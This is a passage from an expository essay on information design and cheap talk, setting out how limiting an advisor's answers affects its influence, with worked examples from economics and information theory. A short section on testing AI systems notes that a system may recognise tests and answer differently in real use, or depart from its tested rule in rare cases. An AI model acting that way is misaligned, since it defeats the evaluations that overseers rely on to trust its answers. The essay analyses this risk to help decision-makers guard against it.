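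An advisor with other aims may prefer a stranger rule. *Explainable Information Design* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a school whose students' averages are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A top company hires students whose expected average is at least 80, and a second company hires those between 40 and 80. The school gets 1 point for each student hired by the top company and 0.9 for each hired by the second. Its best two-grade system gives an A to students above 77.5 or below 2.5, and a B to the rest. The expected average is then exactly 80 for A students and exactly 40 for B students, so the top company hires every A student, the second hires every B student, and the school gets 0.925 points per student on average.

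A school is unlikely to adopt that system, and a decision-maker could reasonably refuse it and insist on ordinary cutoffs, which are much easier to check. In this example the school would lose very little, since giving an A to everyone above 80 and a B to the rest gets it 0.92. More generally, Chen and colleagues prove that if the advisor's payoff is never negative and depends only on the decision-maker's estimate of the state, cutoffs give the advisor at least half the payoff of the best rule with the same number of answers. Bacchiocchi, Cesari and Colomboni (2026) find in *No Extra Signals Needed* that when all states are equally likely, the guaranteed share is still exactly half for two answers but rises to two-thirds for three or more.

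When two answers are permitted, the advisor can replace either answer in its best rule with an interval that starts at one end of the scale and produces the same estimate at least as often. It can therefore do this for the answer that is worth more to it and use the other answer for the rest of the scale. These results are again lower bounds. Cutoffs make the rule easier for the decision-maker to understand and audit, but they may barely reduce the advisor's influence.

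### Whether the best restricted rule is hard to find

If the number of answers is unlimited and there are finitely many states and actions, the advisor can find its best rule with a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem that computers solve quickly. Limiting the answers can make the problem much harder. Dughmi, Kempe and Qiang (2018) prove in *Persuasion with Limited Communication* that, in general, it is NP-hard to guarantee even a fixed fraction of the best payoff, however small. No algorithm can do so efficiently in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

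In a simpler problem, a mediator knows how much a buyer values an item and sends one of M messages to a seller, who then names a price. If the mediator wants to maximize the total gains from trade, a small number of messages is nearly as good as full information, and the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible values. Finding the best rule for choosing messages may be difficult, but an efficient algorithm achieves at least 32% of the best result with two messages and about 63% with many.

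If the mediator wants to maximize the seller's revenue instead, the best rule is easy to find, but the limit on messages can greatly reduce that revenue. In the paper's example, the possible values are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and each is half as likely as the one before, except that the last two are equally likely. With 21 values, the highest is about a million. Without advice, the seller earns 1 on average by charging any of these values, while knowing each buyer's exact value would earn her 11. Each message can bring in at most 1, so two messages earn at most 2. As in the shop example, the advisor is on the decision-maker's side, and the restriction hurts them both.

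Other special cases are easier. Gradwohl and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds the best k-answer rule for many symmetric problems. They also consider options with independent values, where the decision-maker can always choose an option that looks at least as good as the others on her prior information. In that setting, their algorithms get at least 37.5% of the best payoff with two answers and about 63% with many. For grades based on cutoffs, Chen and colleagues show that finding the best cutoffs is NP-hard, but an efficient algorithm can find cutoffs that give at least half the payoff of the best unrestricted rule with the same number of grades.

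This hardness gives the decision-maker very little protection. It applies to the worst cases among large problems, and an advisor doesn't need the best possible rule to have a lot of influence. More importantly, the difficulty disappears when the format is very narrow. With two answers, the advisor only has to choose which two actions to recommend and then solve a linear program for that pair. Even with 1,000 possible actions, there are only 499,500 pairs, which a computer can check one by one. The proof by Dughmi and colleagues relies on formats in which the number of answers grows with the problem. Hardness can also work against the decision-maker, because anyone who wants to know how much influence a format allows has to solve the same problem as the advisor.

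### When the decision-maker prefers fewer answers

The advisor never loses from having more answers, since it can leave the extra ones unused, but the decision-maker sometimes does. Aybas and Turkel's 2021 version shows this with the politician's ads, using a payoff to the voter for each response in each state. For instance, donating is worth 200 to her if the match is strong, 100 if it is weak and −150 if the politician's views are opposed to hers. These payoffs imply the following.

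| What the politician may do | Chance that the voter clicks or donates | Voter's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Show one ad to everyone | 0% | 4 |
| Show three ads | 52.5% | 44 |
| Show two ads, adding mostly weak matches to the strong ones | 37.5% | 56 |
| Show two ads, adding only opposed voters to the strong ones | 37.5% | 31 |
| Tell each voter the truth | 35% | 70 |

When the politician has three ads, a third of the voters who see either persuasive ad are opposed to the politician, and responding to it leaves them considerably worse off. With two ads, there is no separate message for weak matches, so the politician can fill up the donation ad's audience with them. Strong matches still make up only two-thirds of that audience, but most of the rest are now weak matches, who gain 100 from donating, rather than opposed voters, who lose 150. The voter is therefore better off with two ads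 than with three, and she'd be right to support a rule that limits how finely politicians can target their ads.

However, the voter's advantage depends on which rule the politician uses. The politician gets the same 37.5% by adding only opposed voters to the strong matches, as in the fourth row, and the voter is then worse off than with three ads. Aybas and Turkel acknowledge that the politician's best rule isn't unique here, and note that slightly different preferences would make one rule the only best one. A voter deciding whether to support the limit would need to know which rule that would be.

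Limiting the advisor's answers can't help the decision-maker if they want exactly the same thing, and it may not help her even if their interests conflict. In the June 2026 version, a correct action in the technician's situation gains her 0.25 and an incorrect one loses her 1, so her threshold is 80%. With two to six answers, each recommendation leaves her exactly 80% sure, so she gains nothing from the advice on average. With seven answers, the rule described above makes her 87.5% sure, and she gains about 0.09 per pump. She therefore does better to allow the seventh answer, even though it also gives the advisor all the sales it could want.

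All of these comparisons assume that she makes perfect use of whatever she hears. People who don't may have another reason to prefer short answers. Chen and colleagues cite experiments by Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025) in which participants, including loan specialists, made decisions with the help of AI. They made better decisions with coarse categories than with a continuous score that contained more information.

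## When the decision-maker does not know how answers are chosen

The technician and the voter knew the rule behind every answer they received, but most people who take advice don't. If the advisor isn't committed to a rule, the decision-maker has to infer what an answer means from what she knows about the advisor's interests.

### How many answers a biased advisor can use

Suppose an official is setting the budget for a repair. The true cost is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100,000, and she wants the budget to match it. A contractor knows the cost and wants a budget $5,000 above it. For both, the harm from missing their target grows with the square of the miss. If the official believed whatever figure he named, he would add $5,000 to the true cost. If she subtracted $5,000 to correct for this, he would add $10,000, and so on, so she can't rely on exact figures.

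Rough answers can still be credible. Crawford and Sobel solved this example for a state between 0 and 1 and an advisor with bias b, which is 1/20 here. They looked for equilibria, in which neither party can gain by changing only its own strategy. In an equilibrium with N distinct answers, the contractor reports only which of N intervals contains the cost, and the official sets the budget at the midpoint of that interval.

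If the cost lies exactly on a boundary, the contractor must be indifferent between the two neighboring answers, since otherwise he would shift the boundary. The budget he wants, which is b above the boundary, must therefore be halfway between the two midpoints. This is true only if each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. If the first interval has length L, the lengths add up to

N × L + 2N(N − 1)b = 1,

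and L can be positive only if 2N(N − 1)b < 1. With b = 1/20, the left side of this inequality is 0.6 for three answers and 1.2 for four, so the contractor can use at most three.

| Answer | True cost | Budget she sets |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" | $0 to $13,333 | $6,667 |
| "Middle" | $13,333 to $46,667 | $30,000 |
| "High" | $46,667 to $100,000 | $73,333 |

For instance, if the cost is $13,333, the contractor wants $18,333, which is equally far from $6,667 and $30,000. The low answers are the most precise because he never wants to understate the cost.

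The official would learn no more from a ten-point scale than from this three-point one, because the contractor could use the extra points only as synonyms for the three answers. The three answers remove 81% of the expected squared error in her budget. An advisor who shared her aim could remove 89% with three answers and 99% with ten. If the contractor's bias were $25,000 or more, she would learn nothing from him, even if he had only two answers to choose from.

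Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, show that in this example a small chance of replacing the advisor's message with a random one can make both parties better off, for almost every level of bias. They trace the idea to Roger Myerson, who described a sender whose carrier pigeon arrives only half the time. The sender releases the pigeon in only one of two states. If the pigeon always arrived, its absence would prove that the other state held, and in Myerson's game communication would break down. Because the pigeon sometimes fails to arrive, its absence doesn't prove this, and the sender becomes willing to use it honestly.

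### Advisors who want the same action in every state

The contractor wants a smaller budget when the repair is cheap, but the prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the facts, so without commitment he gets no convictions. If one answer led to conviction more often than another, he would give it about every defendant, so all his answers must lead to conviction equally often. The judge's posterior probabilities of guilt average 0.3, so at least one answer leaves her at 0.3 or below, where she acquits, and she must therefore acquit after every answer.

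An advisor like this can do better if the decision-maker has more options. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) describes a think tank advising a lawmaker on two reforms. One reform is good and the other bad, and the lawmaker initially thinks each is equally likely to be the good one. He passes a reform if he is more than 75% sure it is good, is indifferent at exactly 75%, and otherwise keeps the status quo. The think tank gets 2 if he passes reform 2, 1 if he passes reform 1, and 0 if he passes neither.

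If the lawmaker trusted every recommendation, the think tank would always recommend reform 2. In equilibrium, it recommends reform 2 whenever that reform is good and also in a third of the cases where reform 1 is good. A lawmaker who hears "reform 2" is then exactly 75% sure that reform 2 is good, and he follows the recommendation half the time. The think tank recommends reform 1 only when it is good, so he always follows that recommendation. Either answer earns the think tank 1 on average, so it gains nothing by lying. With commitment it would earn 5/3, and if it said nothing it would earn 0.

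In general, every answer that such an advisor uses must give it the same payoff, because it would drop any answer that gave less. The previous section described an advisor's best payoff with commitment as a string pulled tight over a graph. Without commitment, the string can only cross dips in the graph horizontally, which fills each dip to the height of its lower side. The think tank's graph has height 1 where the lawmaker is confident in reform 1, 0 in the middle and 2 where he is confident in reform 2, so the dip is filled up to 1. The prosecutor's graph is a single step up, with no dip to fill. Lipnowski and Ravid call the filled-in curve the *quasiconcave envelope*.

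They also prove a simple test for whether an advisor can get a given payoff above what silence would earn. It can if and only if some answering rule gives it at least that payoff after every answer. Aybas and Turkel show that the same test works when the advisor is limited to k answers, as long as the rule uses no more than k.

The limit on answers matters much more without commitment. In the pump example, the technician needs to be at least 80% sure that a part is faulty. With six answers or fewer, at least one leaves her less sure than that. The advisor earns nothing from the least favorable answer and so, by the test, can't earn anything at all. With seven answers, she can follow every recommendation. Each one earns the advisor the same commission, so the advisor has no reason to give a false one.

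| Answers allowed | Parts replaced, with commitment | Parts replaced, without commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 0% |
| 4 | 47% | 0% |
| 6 | 78% | 0% |
| 7 or 8 | 100% | 100% |

A short format can also be all that an advisor needs. In another of Lipnowski and Ravid's examples, a broker earns a fee on every trade and advises an investor who already holds the amount that seems best on average. However much the broker is allowed to say, in the best equilibrium for both, the broker says only whether the ideal holding is above or below its median. With a lower fee, the investor pays less for the advice, but it is no more precise.

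Some of these equilibria are fragile. For example, the lawmaker must follow exactly half of the recommendations for reform 2, even though he is indifferent between following and ignoring each one. *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (2023) examines which equilibria survive if the decision-maker has a tiny amount of private information. It also cites Diehl and Kuzmics (2021), who show that in a related model, uncertainty about what the advisor wants rules out informative talk.

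### Rules that bind only partly

Many advisors can commit only partly to a rule for choosing answers. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies an advisor who commissions a report by a known rule but can sometimes secretly replace the result. Suppose the prosecutor can do this in a known share of cases, and reports "guilty" whenever he can. To keep the judge's trust, he has to make the investigation flag fewer innocent defendants, so that no more than 3/7 of them are reported guilty overall. He can do this and keep his 60% conviction rate as long as he can replace at most 3/7 of the reports. At exactly 3/7, the investigation has to be perfectly accurate. If he could replace any more, the judge would stop believing "guilty", and his conviction rate would fall to zero.

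The judge is right 70% of the time on both sides of that point. The three show that in other problems the decision-maker can benefit when the advisor becomes less trustworthy, because the advisor then has to offer better information to persuade her at all.

*Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2024) studies a decision-maker who can check only how often the advisor gives each answer. The paper calls a rule credible if the advisor can't gain by swapping answers between cases while keeping the totals the same. If the advisor's payoff doesn't depend on the state, every rule is credible. A prosecutor who must return "guilty" for exactly 60 defendants in 100 gets 60 convictions whichever defendants he picks, so he has no reason to depart from his original rule. Checking the totals therefore restores all the influence he lost by being unable to commit to a rule, and the judge gains nothing from the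 check.

The check fails when the advisor does care which cases get which answer. Lin and Liu's example is a seller of goods whose quality only the seller knows, such as used cars. With full commitment, the seller would do best to reveal the quality of every car. But if buyers can check only the totals, the seller would put the "good" labels on bad cars and keep the good cars, which are worth more to the seller. Buyers anticipate this, so the seller can't credibly disclose anything useful.

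### What testing can establish about an AI system

A trained AI system that nobody modifies computes its answers by a fixed procedure, so it has an answering rule. The results on commitment apply to it only if the decision-maker knows that rule. Suppose the official who approves building projects runs a system on 500 old projects and already knows which were sound. She can estimate how often it answers "yes" for sound and unsound projects separately, which is much more informative than the total number of "yes" answers.

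Her estimate is reliable only if the system treats live projects as it treated the old ones. It may not if the projects have changed, the developer has updated the system, or the system can distinguish a test from real use and answers differently. Tests also tend to miss rare departures from the system's usual rule. If a system departs from its rule in one case in 1,000, there is a 61% chance that 500 tests will include no departures. Even a few departures could matter a great deal if they involve the most valuable projects.

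If she knows roughly how often the system departs from the tested rule, partial commitment is a good model. Suppose the system was perfectly accurate in testing but answers "yes" regardless of the truth in some share of live cases. With a prior of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.5, she should follow "yes" only if that share is at most 25%. If she has no idea how often the system departs from the rule, or wrongly assumes that it never does, none of these models protects her.

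Counting answers in live use gives her some protection. In the first section, she expected a "yes" for 26 projects in 100, so she would soon notice if the system answered "yes" to everything. But a system that kept to 26 could still say "yes" only to unsound projects and reject all 20 sound ones. She would then make 54 correct decisions in 100, compared with 80 if she ignored the system. A contractor would have a reason to want this if it made more money on unsound projects, but not if it earned the same fee on every project. To detect the problem, she would have to find out later which projects were sound.

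### Trusting a rule that the advisor isn't following

Now suppose the judge believes that "guilty" is always true, but the prosecutor can say anything. He calls every defendant guilty, so she convicts all 100, and her correct verdicts fall from 70 to 30. Like the official in the first section who trusted the wrong rule, she does worse than she would with no advice.

Her loss depends on how far the actual rule is from the one she assumes. If she convicts on every "guilty" and the prosecutor flags a share x of innocent defendants, she makes 70x − 30 more mistakes per 100 cases than she would without advice. The advice therefore harms her only if x is above 3/7. If she instead ignored an accurate investigation because she thought it always returned "guilty", she would make 30 avoidable mistakes per 100 cases, the same number as without the investigation.

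Most audiences contain both trusting and skeptical people. Blume and colleagues describe work by Navin Kartik, Marco Ottaviani and Francesco Squintani (2007) in which advisors exaggerate when some listeners are credulous or when lying hurts the advisor. Listeners who expect exaggeration can discount it, while credulous listeners take it literally and end up with wrong beliefs.

An advisor that states only true facts can also mislead people. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) studies algorithms that show a person a few facts from a long file. In its model, a *sophisticated* reader considers why the algorithm chose those facts, while a *naive* reader takes them at face value. Suppose a building project has had ten inspections, and the contractor's system shows an official three that the project passed. A naive official treats them as typical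 results, while a sophisticated one realizes that the system could have found three passes for almost any project and learns very little from them.

Guo and Spiess mostly assume that the designer and the reader want the same thing, and they find that misreading can still cause large errors. In one example, a file contains two numbers, and the algorithm may show only one. The first is 0 or 1, the second is 0 or 9, and all four combinations are equally likely. The algorithm shows the first number if their sum is odd and the second if it is even. Sophisticated readers can always work out both numbers. If they see that the first is 1, for instance, they know the sum is odd, so the second must be 0. Naive readers have to guess the hidden number, and their average squared error is 10.25. If the algorithm always showed the second number, their error would be only 0.25.

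This rule uses the choice of number as a code, so it is useless to a reader who doesn't know the code. Guo and Spiess recommend designing for naive readers, because sophisticated readers do at least as well with the same rule. They tested this approach with simulated readers and data on 1,500 homes in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area. An algorithm that chose up to ten facts for each home cut the readers' error by more than half compared with showing the same facts for every home. It also did better than showing all 43 facts, because some of the extra facts misled the readers more than they helped.

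### Errors in using a rule that one knows

The judge can also know the rule and still draw the wrong conclusion. *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2022) extends the string-over-a-graph method to decision-makers who update wrongly but consistently, so that the correct posterior determines which wrong one they reach. The two examples below apply such errors to the judge, with the prosecutor again committed to a rule that the judge knows.

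| How the judge updates | Innocent defendants flagged | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 43% | 60% | 70% |
| Moves only halfway from her prior to the correct posterior | 18% | 43% | 87% |
| Forgets that 70% of defendants are innocent | almost 100% | almost 100% | just over 30% |

The last judge reasons as if half of all defendants were guilty. Any report that is even slightly more common for guilty defendants than for innocent ones convinces her, so the prosecutor can report nearly everyone as guilty. She does almost as badly as the judge who believes every "guilty", although nobody has deceived her about the rule. To avoid a loss, she needs both to know the rule and to apply it correctly.

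The second judge does better than one who makes no error at all. She requires a correct posterior of 0.7 before she feels 50% sure, so the prosecutor has to give her stronger evidence. Stubbornness protects her here in the same way that a higher threshold would. It would hurt her if the evidence came from an advisor who took no account of how she reacts. (These are errors about a single answer; others build up over many.)

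### Framing and interpretation

An advisor who can use more words can influence how the decision-maker thinks about the evidence. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) defines a *framing* as a message that is the same in every state but still changes the decision-maker's prior. In its main example, a clothing brand chooses one slogan for a whole line of products and sets a different discount for each. The slogan is the framing, and the discounts work like answers because they can reveal something about each product's quality.

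Suppose the prosecutor's opening speech about rising crime makes the judge think that 40% of defendants are guilty, when the true figure is still 30%. The prosecutor can then flag two-thirds of innocent defendants and keep her posterior at 0.5. Out of every 100 defendants, she convicts 77 and reaches the correct verdict for 53. That is 17 fewer correct verdicts than she would reach without the speech, which contains no information about any defendant.

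If the prosecutor can't adjust his investigation to the judge's new prior, a small change in framing can have a large effect. His original rule was just strong enough for a prior of 0.3, so a speech that lowered her prior to 0.29 would reduce his convictions from 60% to zero. Dütting and colleagues prove that such jumps are typical when the answering rule is fixed, and that finding even a nearly optimal framing is NP-hard in that case. If the advisor chooses the framing and the rule together, the jumps disappear and the problem becomes easier. Dütting and colleagues also used GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 to search for slogans and to predict how consumers would react. The slogans they found were good by the models' own estimates, which are weaker evidence than the reactions of real consumers would be.

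An advisor can also offer a new interpretation of facts that the decision-maker already has. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's *Using Models to Persuade* (2021), people adopt a proposed interpretation if it explains the known facts better than their own does. For example, suppose a builder's last four projects were two failures followed by two successes. A client who assumes that the success rate is constant, and at first considers every rate equally plausible, gives the next project a 50% chance of success. Under her assumptions, that exact record had a probability of 1/30. A salesman tells her that new management took over after the second project, so the earlier results don't count. Under his account, the record had a probability of 1/9. Because this explains the record better, she adopts it and raises her estimate to 75%. The salesman can invent the story after seeing the record and place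 the change of management wherever it helps him most.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that this kind of persuasion has a limit, because the better an interpretation explains the facts, the less surprising the facts become and the less reason they give anyone to change their mind. Competing persuaders don't necessarily help, because each tries to offer an interpretation that fits better, and their audience may end up learning little from the facts.

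A one-word answer is too short to include the speech about crime or the story about new management. This advantage of a narrow format doesn't depend on the decision-maker knowing the answering rule. However, whoever writes the question and the answer labels can still frame the decision. When Fox screened the humanities grants, he asked ChatGPT whether each one related "at all" to DEI, wording that encourages a "Yes." for even a slight connection.

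## Many decisions served by one limited channel

The judge heard one answer per defendant and the technician one per pump, but an advisor often has fewer answers than decisions to cover. A laboratory might allow an AI system 500 yes-or-no answers about 1,000 planned experiments. The earlier results about the number of answers don't settle how much such an advisor can achieve, because one answer can carry a little information about several decisions. It is better here to count bits. Most models of strategic advice assume an unlimited channel, as *Semantic Rate Distortion and Posterior Design* (2026) notes, but a few economists and engineers have worked out what happens when the channel is limited.

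### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. If a project is good with probability p, the uncertainty about it is

H(p) = −p × log2(p) − (1 − p) × log2(1 − p).

A project that is equally likely to be good or bad has an entropy of 1 bit. Someone who is 7/8 sure it is good still has 7/8 × 0.193 + 1/8 × 3 ≈ 0.54 bits of uncertainty.

*Mutual information* is the average amount by which an answer reduces entropy. Suppose an advisor says "yes" about 4/7 of such projects, which leaves the listener 7/8 sure that they are good, and "no" about the rest, which are all bad. The average uncertainty left is 4/7 × 0.54 + 3/7 × 0 ≈ 0.31 bits, so the answer carries about 0.69 bits. (The 0.28 bits that the judge learned from the prosecutor's investigation was also a mutual information.)

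The *capacity* of a channel is the largest mutual information between its input and output. A reliable yes-or-no channel has a capacity of 1 bit. If the channel flips one answer in four at random, its capacity is 1 − H(1/4), or about 0.19 bits. Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that by encoding long batches together, people can send information through such a channel at any rate below its capacity with almost no errors.

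### Half as many answers as projects

*Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (Le Treust and Tomala, 2019) describes a firm that presents many projects to a board of investors. Each project is good with probability 1/2, independently of the others. Approving a good project earns the investors 1 and approving a bad one costs them 7, so their threshold for approval is a 7/8 probability that the project is good. The firm wants as many approvals as possible and is committed to an answering rule that the investors know.

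With one answer per project, the firm can reach the p/T ceiling of (1/2)/(7/8) = 4/7 by saying "yes" about every good project and one in seven bad projects. If the investors allow only one yes-or-no answer for every two projects, the firm could ignore half of its projects and use its answers on the others. It would then win approval for 4/7 of that half, or 2/7 of the total.

The advisor does better by sorting the projects into pairs and giving one answer about each pair. It says "yes" if both projects are good, "no" if both are bad, and "yes" with probability 1/6 if only one is good. Out of 24 pairs, on average 6 contain two good projects, 6 contain two bad ones and 12 are mixed. The investors hear "yes" about the 6 good pairs and, on average, 2 of the mixed ones. Those 8 pairs contain 16 projects, of which 14 are good. That is exactly 7/8, so the investors approve all 16, one-third of the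 48 projects.

Pairing still leaves much of the channel unused. It tells the investors only about 0.22 bits about each project, when the channel could carry 0.5. The firm can use the rest by treating a very long list of projects as a single problem. Let λ be the share of projects that the investors approve, and p the probability that a project they reject is good. The best the firm can do is the solution of two equations:

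1/2 = λ × 7/8 + (1 − λ) × p

1/2 = λ × H(7/8) + (1 − λ) × H(p)

The first is the usual condition that posteriors average to the prior. The second is that half a bit of uncertainty per project must remain on average, because the investors start with 1 bit and the channel can remove only half of it. The solution is λ ≈ 0.519 and p ≈ 0.095.

| How the firm uses its answers | Projects approved |
|---|---|
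| One answer for every two projects, half the projects ignored | 2/7 ≈ 28.6% |
| One answer for every two projects, in pairs | 1/3 ≈ 33.3% |
| One answer for every two projects, very many linked | 51.9% |
| Unrestricted | 4/7 ≈ 57.1% |

To see how linking works, suppose there are 1,000 projects and the firm can give 500 answers. Before the firm learns which projects are good, it and the investors agree on a numbered list of about 2^500 patterns, each marking 519 randomly chosen projects for approval. The firm then looks for a pattern in which about 7/8 of the marked projects are good and uses its 500 answers to send that pattern's number. A random pattern fits this well with a probability of roughly 1 in 2^500, so the list is about long enough to contain one. The list is too long to write out, so a real firm would need a cleverer code, but in principle 500 answers are enough to identify such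 a pattern.

Investors don't have to accept the decoded message, although engineers usually assume that a receiver will. They can use all 500 answers to work out the probability that each project is good, and approve a project only if that probability justifies it. The new part of Le Treust and Tomala's proof shows that for nearly all projects this probability is close to the one the firm intended. The firm can allow for the small differences by aiming slightly above 7/8.

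The investors break even in every row of the table, because a project that is good with probability 7/8 has an expected return of zero. Limiting the number of answers therefore reduces the number of approvals the firm gets without earning the investors anything.

### The general limit

Le Treust and Tomala prove a theorem that covers any number of states and actions. Suppose an advisor faces n independent copies of the same problem and can make k uses of a channel with capacity C, which gives it kC/n bits per decision. Let V(c) be the highest payoff the advisor could get in a single copy if its answer had at most c bits of mutual information with the state. The advisor's average payoff across the n copies can't exceed V(kC/n), but it can get arbitrarily close to this limit as n grows with k/n fixed.

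The limit follows from three facts:

1. Everything the decision-maker receives contains at most kC bits about the states, however the advisor encodes it.
2. Because the states are independent, the amounts she learns about each of them add up to no more than that total. The average is therefore at most kC/n.
3. If one picks a decision at random, the advisor's whole scheme acts on it like a single answering rule with that average mutual information. No such rule pays more than V(kC/n).

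The same limit applies if the advisor sends one message from a list of m, which provides log2(m)/n bits per decision. It also applies to an advisor without commitment, since commitment can only help an advisor facing a rational listener. If the decisions are of several kinds, the capacity limits only the total information about all of them, so the advisor can use most of its bits on the decisions that benefit it most.

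Halving the capacity never reduces the advisor's gain by more than half, because the advisor can always keep its old rule for half of the decisions and stay silent about the rest, as the firm did when it won 2/7. Linking decisions usually lets it keep much more than half. Solving the two equations for smaller capacities gives the following results.

| Yes-or-no answers per project | Approvals, at most | Lost in the latest halving |
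|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.1% | |
| 1/2 | 51.9% | 9% |
| 1/4 | 36.1% | 30% |
| 1/8 | 21.9% | 39% |

The firm loses little from the first cut, partly because its best unrestricted rule uses only 0.69 bits per project rather than a full bit. Once capacity is scarce, the firm loses close to half of its remaining approvals with each further halving, so a limit on answers works well only if it is severe.

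Adding noise to the answers is also weaker protection than it looks. Suppose the firm has one answer per project, but the channel flips one answer in four. With a single project, even a perfectly honest "yes" leaves the investors only 75% sure, so they never approve. With very many projects, the firm can encode them together and win approval for 29.8%, more than half of what it gets from a perfect channel. (Noise can't help a committed advisor, as it sometimes helps in cheap talk, because such an advisor could have added the noise itself.)

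A tight information limit can also change the kind of rule that works best. In another of Le Treust and Tomala's examples, the investors can choose between two opposite bets. One pays off if the state is good and the other if it is bad, and the firm earns a fee on either. With a perfect channel, the firm would tell the truth and the investors would always bet. With the noisy channel and only two recommendations, the firm gets bets in 29.8% of cases. Adding a third recommendation, "do nothing", which leaves the investors at even odds, raises this to 41.3%. The firm saves its information for the cases where it can move the investors' beliefs all the way to a threshold for betting. Without a limit on information, the advisor never needs more answers than there are states, but here it needs three answers for two states.

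### How many actions one bit can produce

The theorem also leads to a simple price, in bits, for each action. Suppose the decision-maker's prior p is below her threshold T. An answer that persuades her to act must move her belief at least from p to T, and on average each action uses at least

T × log2(T/p) + (1 − T) × log2((1 − T)/(1 − p))

bits. This quantity is the *relative entropy* between the two beliefs. Mutual information is the average relative entropy between posterior and prior, so answers that don't lead to action can't make up for the cost of those that do. For the examples used so far, the prices are:

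| Action | Prior | Threshold | Bits per action, at least | Actions per bit, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a project | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.46 | 2.2 |
| Convict a defendant | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 8.0 |
| Evacuate a building | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 49 |
| Take a one-in-a-million action | 0.000001 | 0.5 | 9.0 | 0.11 |

For example, a whole number from 0 to 100 carries at most 6.7 bits, so a firm that can only answer with one can't get more than about 15 projects approved on average, even if it has thousands. A simple scheme gets about half that many approved. The firm sorts 800 projects into 100 groups of eight and names one group in which at least seven projects are good, and the investors approve all eight. Such a group exists 97% of the time. If there isn't one, the firm answers 0.

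These figures apply only when the decisions are independent and people interpret the answers correctly. If all 1,000 projects depended on whether the same technology works, one "yes" could get all of them approved, and the firm would win 571 approvals on average from a single answer. Investors who wrongly took "yes" to mean that every project was good would approve all 1,000 even if the projects were independent.

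### Whether bits also limit consequences

In physics there is a limit that seems to connect the information someone receives to the effect they can have. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, study a controller that acts on a physical system, such as a thermostat or a device that steadies a chaotic process. They measure its success by how much it lowers the system's entropy, because holding a system in a chosen state means making its state more certain. They prove that

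entropy reduction with information ≤ greatest possible reduction without it + mutual information.

Each bit the controller gathers therefore adds at most one bit to the entropy reduction that a blind controller could achieve. Touchette and Lloyd call feedback control "essentially a zero sum game" for this reason. For advice, the decision-maker is the controller, and the advisor's answer is the information she gathers.

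Suppose a technician wants ten valves closed, but each is equally likely to be open or closed and she can't see which. If she can only switch a valve to its other position, doing so blindly doesn't help, because the valve is still equally likely to be open or closed. One yes-or-no answer about a valve lets her make sure it is closed, which removes one of the ten bits of uncertainty. But if she has a lever that closes every valve, she can remove all ten bits without any advice. The information limit applies only to what she gains beyond what she could achieve by acting blindly.

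The proof in Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* starts after the controller has received a particular answer. The controller is then like a blind controller that started with less uncertainty, so its action can reduce the entropy by no more than the best blind action could. Averaged over all the answers, the total reduction is at most this blind amount plus the uncertainty that the answers removed.

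John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, conjectured a more general rule, that observing N bits about the world can add at most N bits of optimization. Entropy alone doesn't show whether an outcome is the one somebody wanted, so *Measuring Optimization Power* counts "bits of optimization" by how unlikely an equally good outcome would be by chance. Achieving a one-in-1,024 result takes 10 bits. Wentworth's own definition is closer to channel capacity. It is the number of bits an observer could learn about someone's randomly chosen goal from the outcome of their actions.

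A password provides a counterexample to the conjecture. Suppose a machine accepts a million-bit message together with a guess at a random 50-bit password. If the guess is right, the machine carries out the message exactly, and otherwise it does nothing. Someone who doesn't know the password has a 1 in 2^50 chance of guessing it, so on average they control about a billionth of a bit of the outcome. Someone who knows it controls a million bits, so 50 bits of information add almost a million bits of control.

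Even one bit of information can have a large effect. Suppose the machine carries out a million-bit message only if its last bit matches a hidden coin flip. Someone who knows the result can control 999,999 bits, while someone who doesn't can control only about half a million, because half of the possible messages will fail.

### Why the physical limit survives the password

Touchette and Lloyd's theorem still holds for the password machine because it compares the informed controller with the best result a blind controller could get from *any* starting distribution, including one in which the password is always the same. With that distribution, a blind controller can enter the right password every time. If the machine erases a million random bits when it receives the right password, the blind controller reduces the entropy by a million bits. The theorem's limit for the informed controller is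 then a million bits plus 50, which is too high to restrict it.

*Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem, notes that the inequality is false if both controllers start from the same distribution. In one of its examples, a machine has a five-bit code. Entering the right code resets the machine to 00000, and entering a wrong one puts it into one of the other 31 states at random. Only two codes are possible, and they are equally likely. A person who hears which one is right always resets the machine, which removes the full 1 bit of uncertainty. A person who has to guess leaves the machine with about 3.5 bits of uncertainty. One bit of advice therefore makes a difference of 3.5 bits. This doesn't violate the theorem, because its baseline is zero here, but that baseline comes from someone who already knew the code.

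Replacing entropy with the decision-maker's expected payoff doesn't produce a more useful limit. The best blind case would again be one in which she already knew the right action, so the theorem would imply only that advice can't make her better off than she would be if she knew the right action.

Many arrangements in institutions work like locks, and the people who run them already know how they operate. When an official restricts an advisor to one word, the restriction applies only to what the advisor adds. One could object that passwords are artificial and that most of the physical world doesn't respond so strongly to a short input, or that a full count of the bits might include everything the person already had to know about the machine. Both objections may be fair as points about physics rather than about institutions.

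A short format prevents an advisor from handing over a long secret. A single yes-or-no answer can at most double someone's chance of guessing a random 50-bit password, and the chance remains negligible. But a short format gives no such protection if the decision-maker already has the password and is waiting to hear whether to use it. If an official will sign a billion-dollar contract on hearing "yes", a one-bit answer is enough to release the money. Shortening the advisor's answers wouldn't help her, but she could release the money in stages and ask for separate evidence before each one.

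## Limits that hold however people react to an answer

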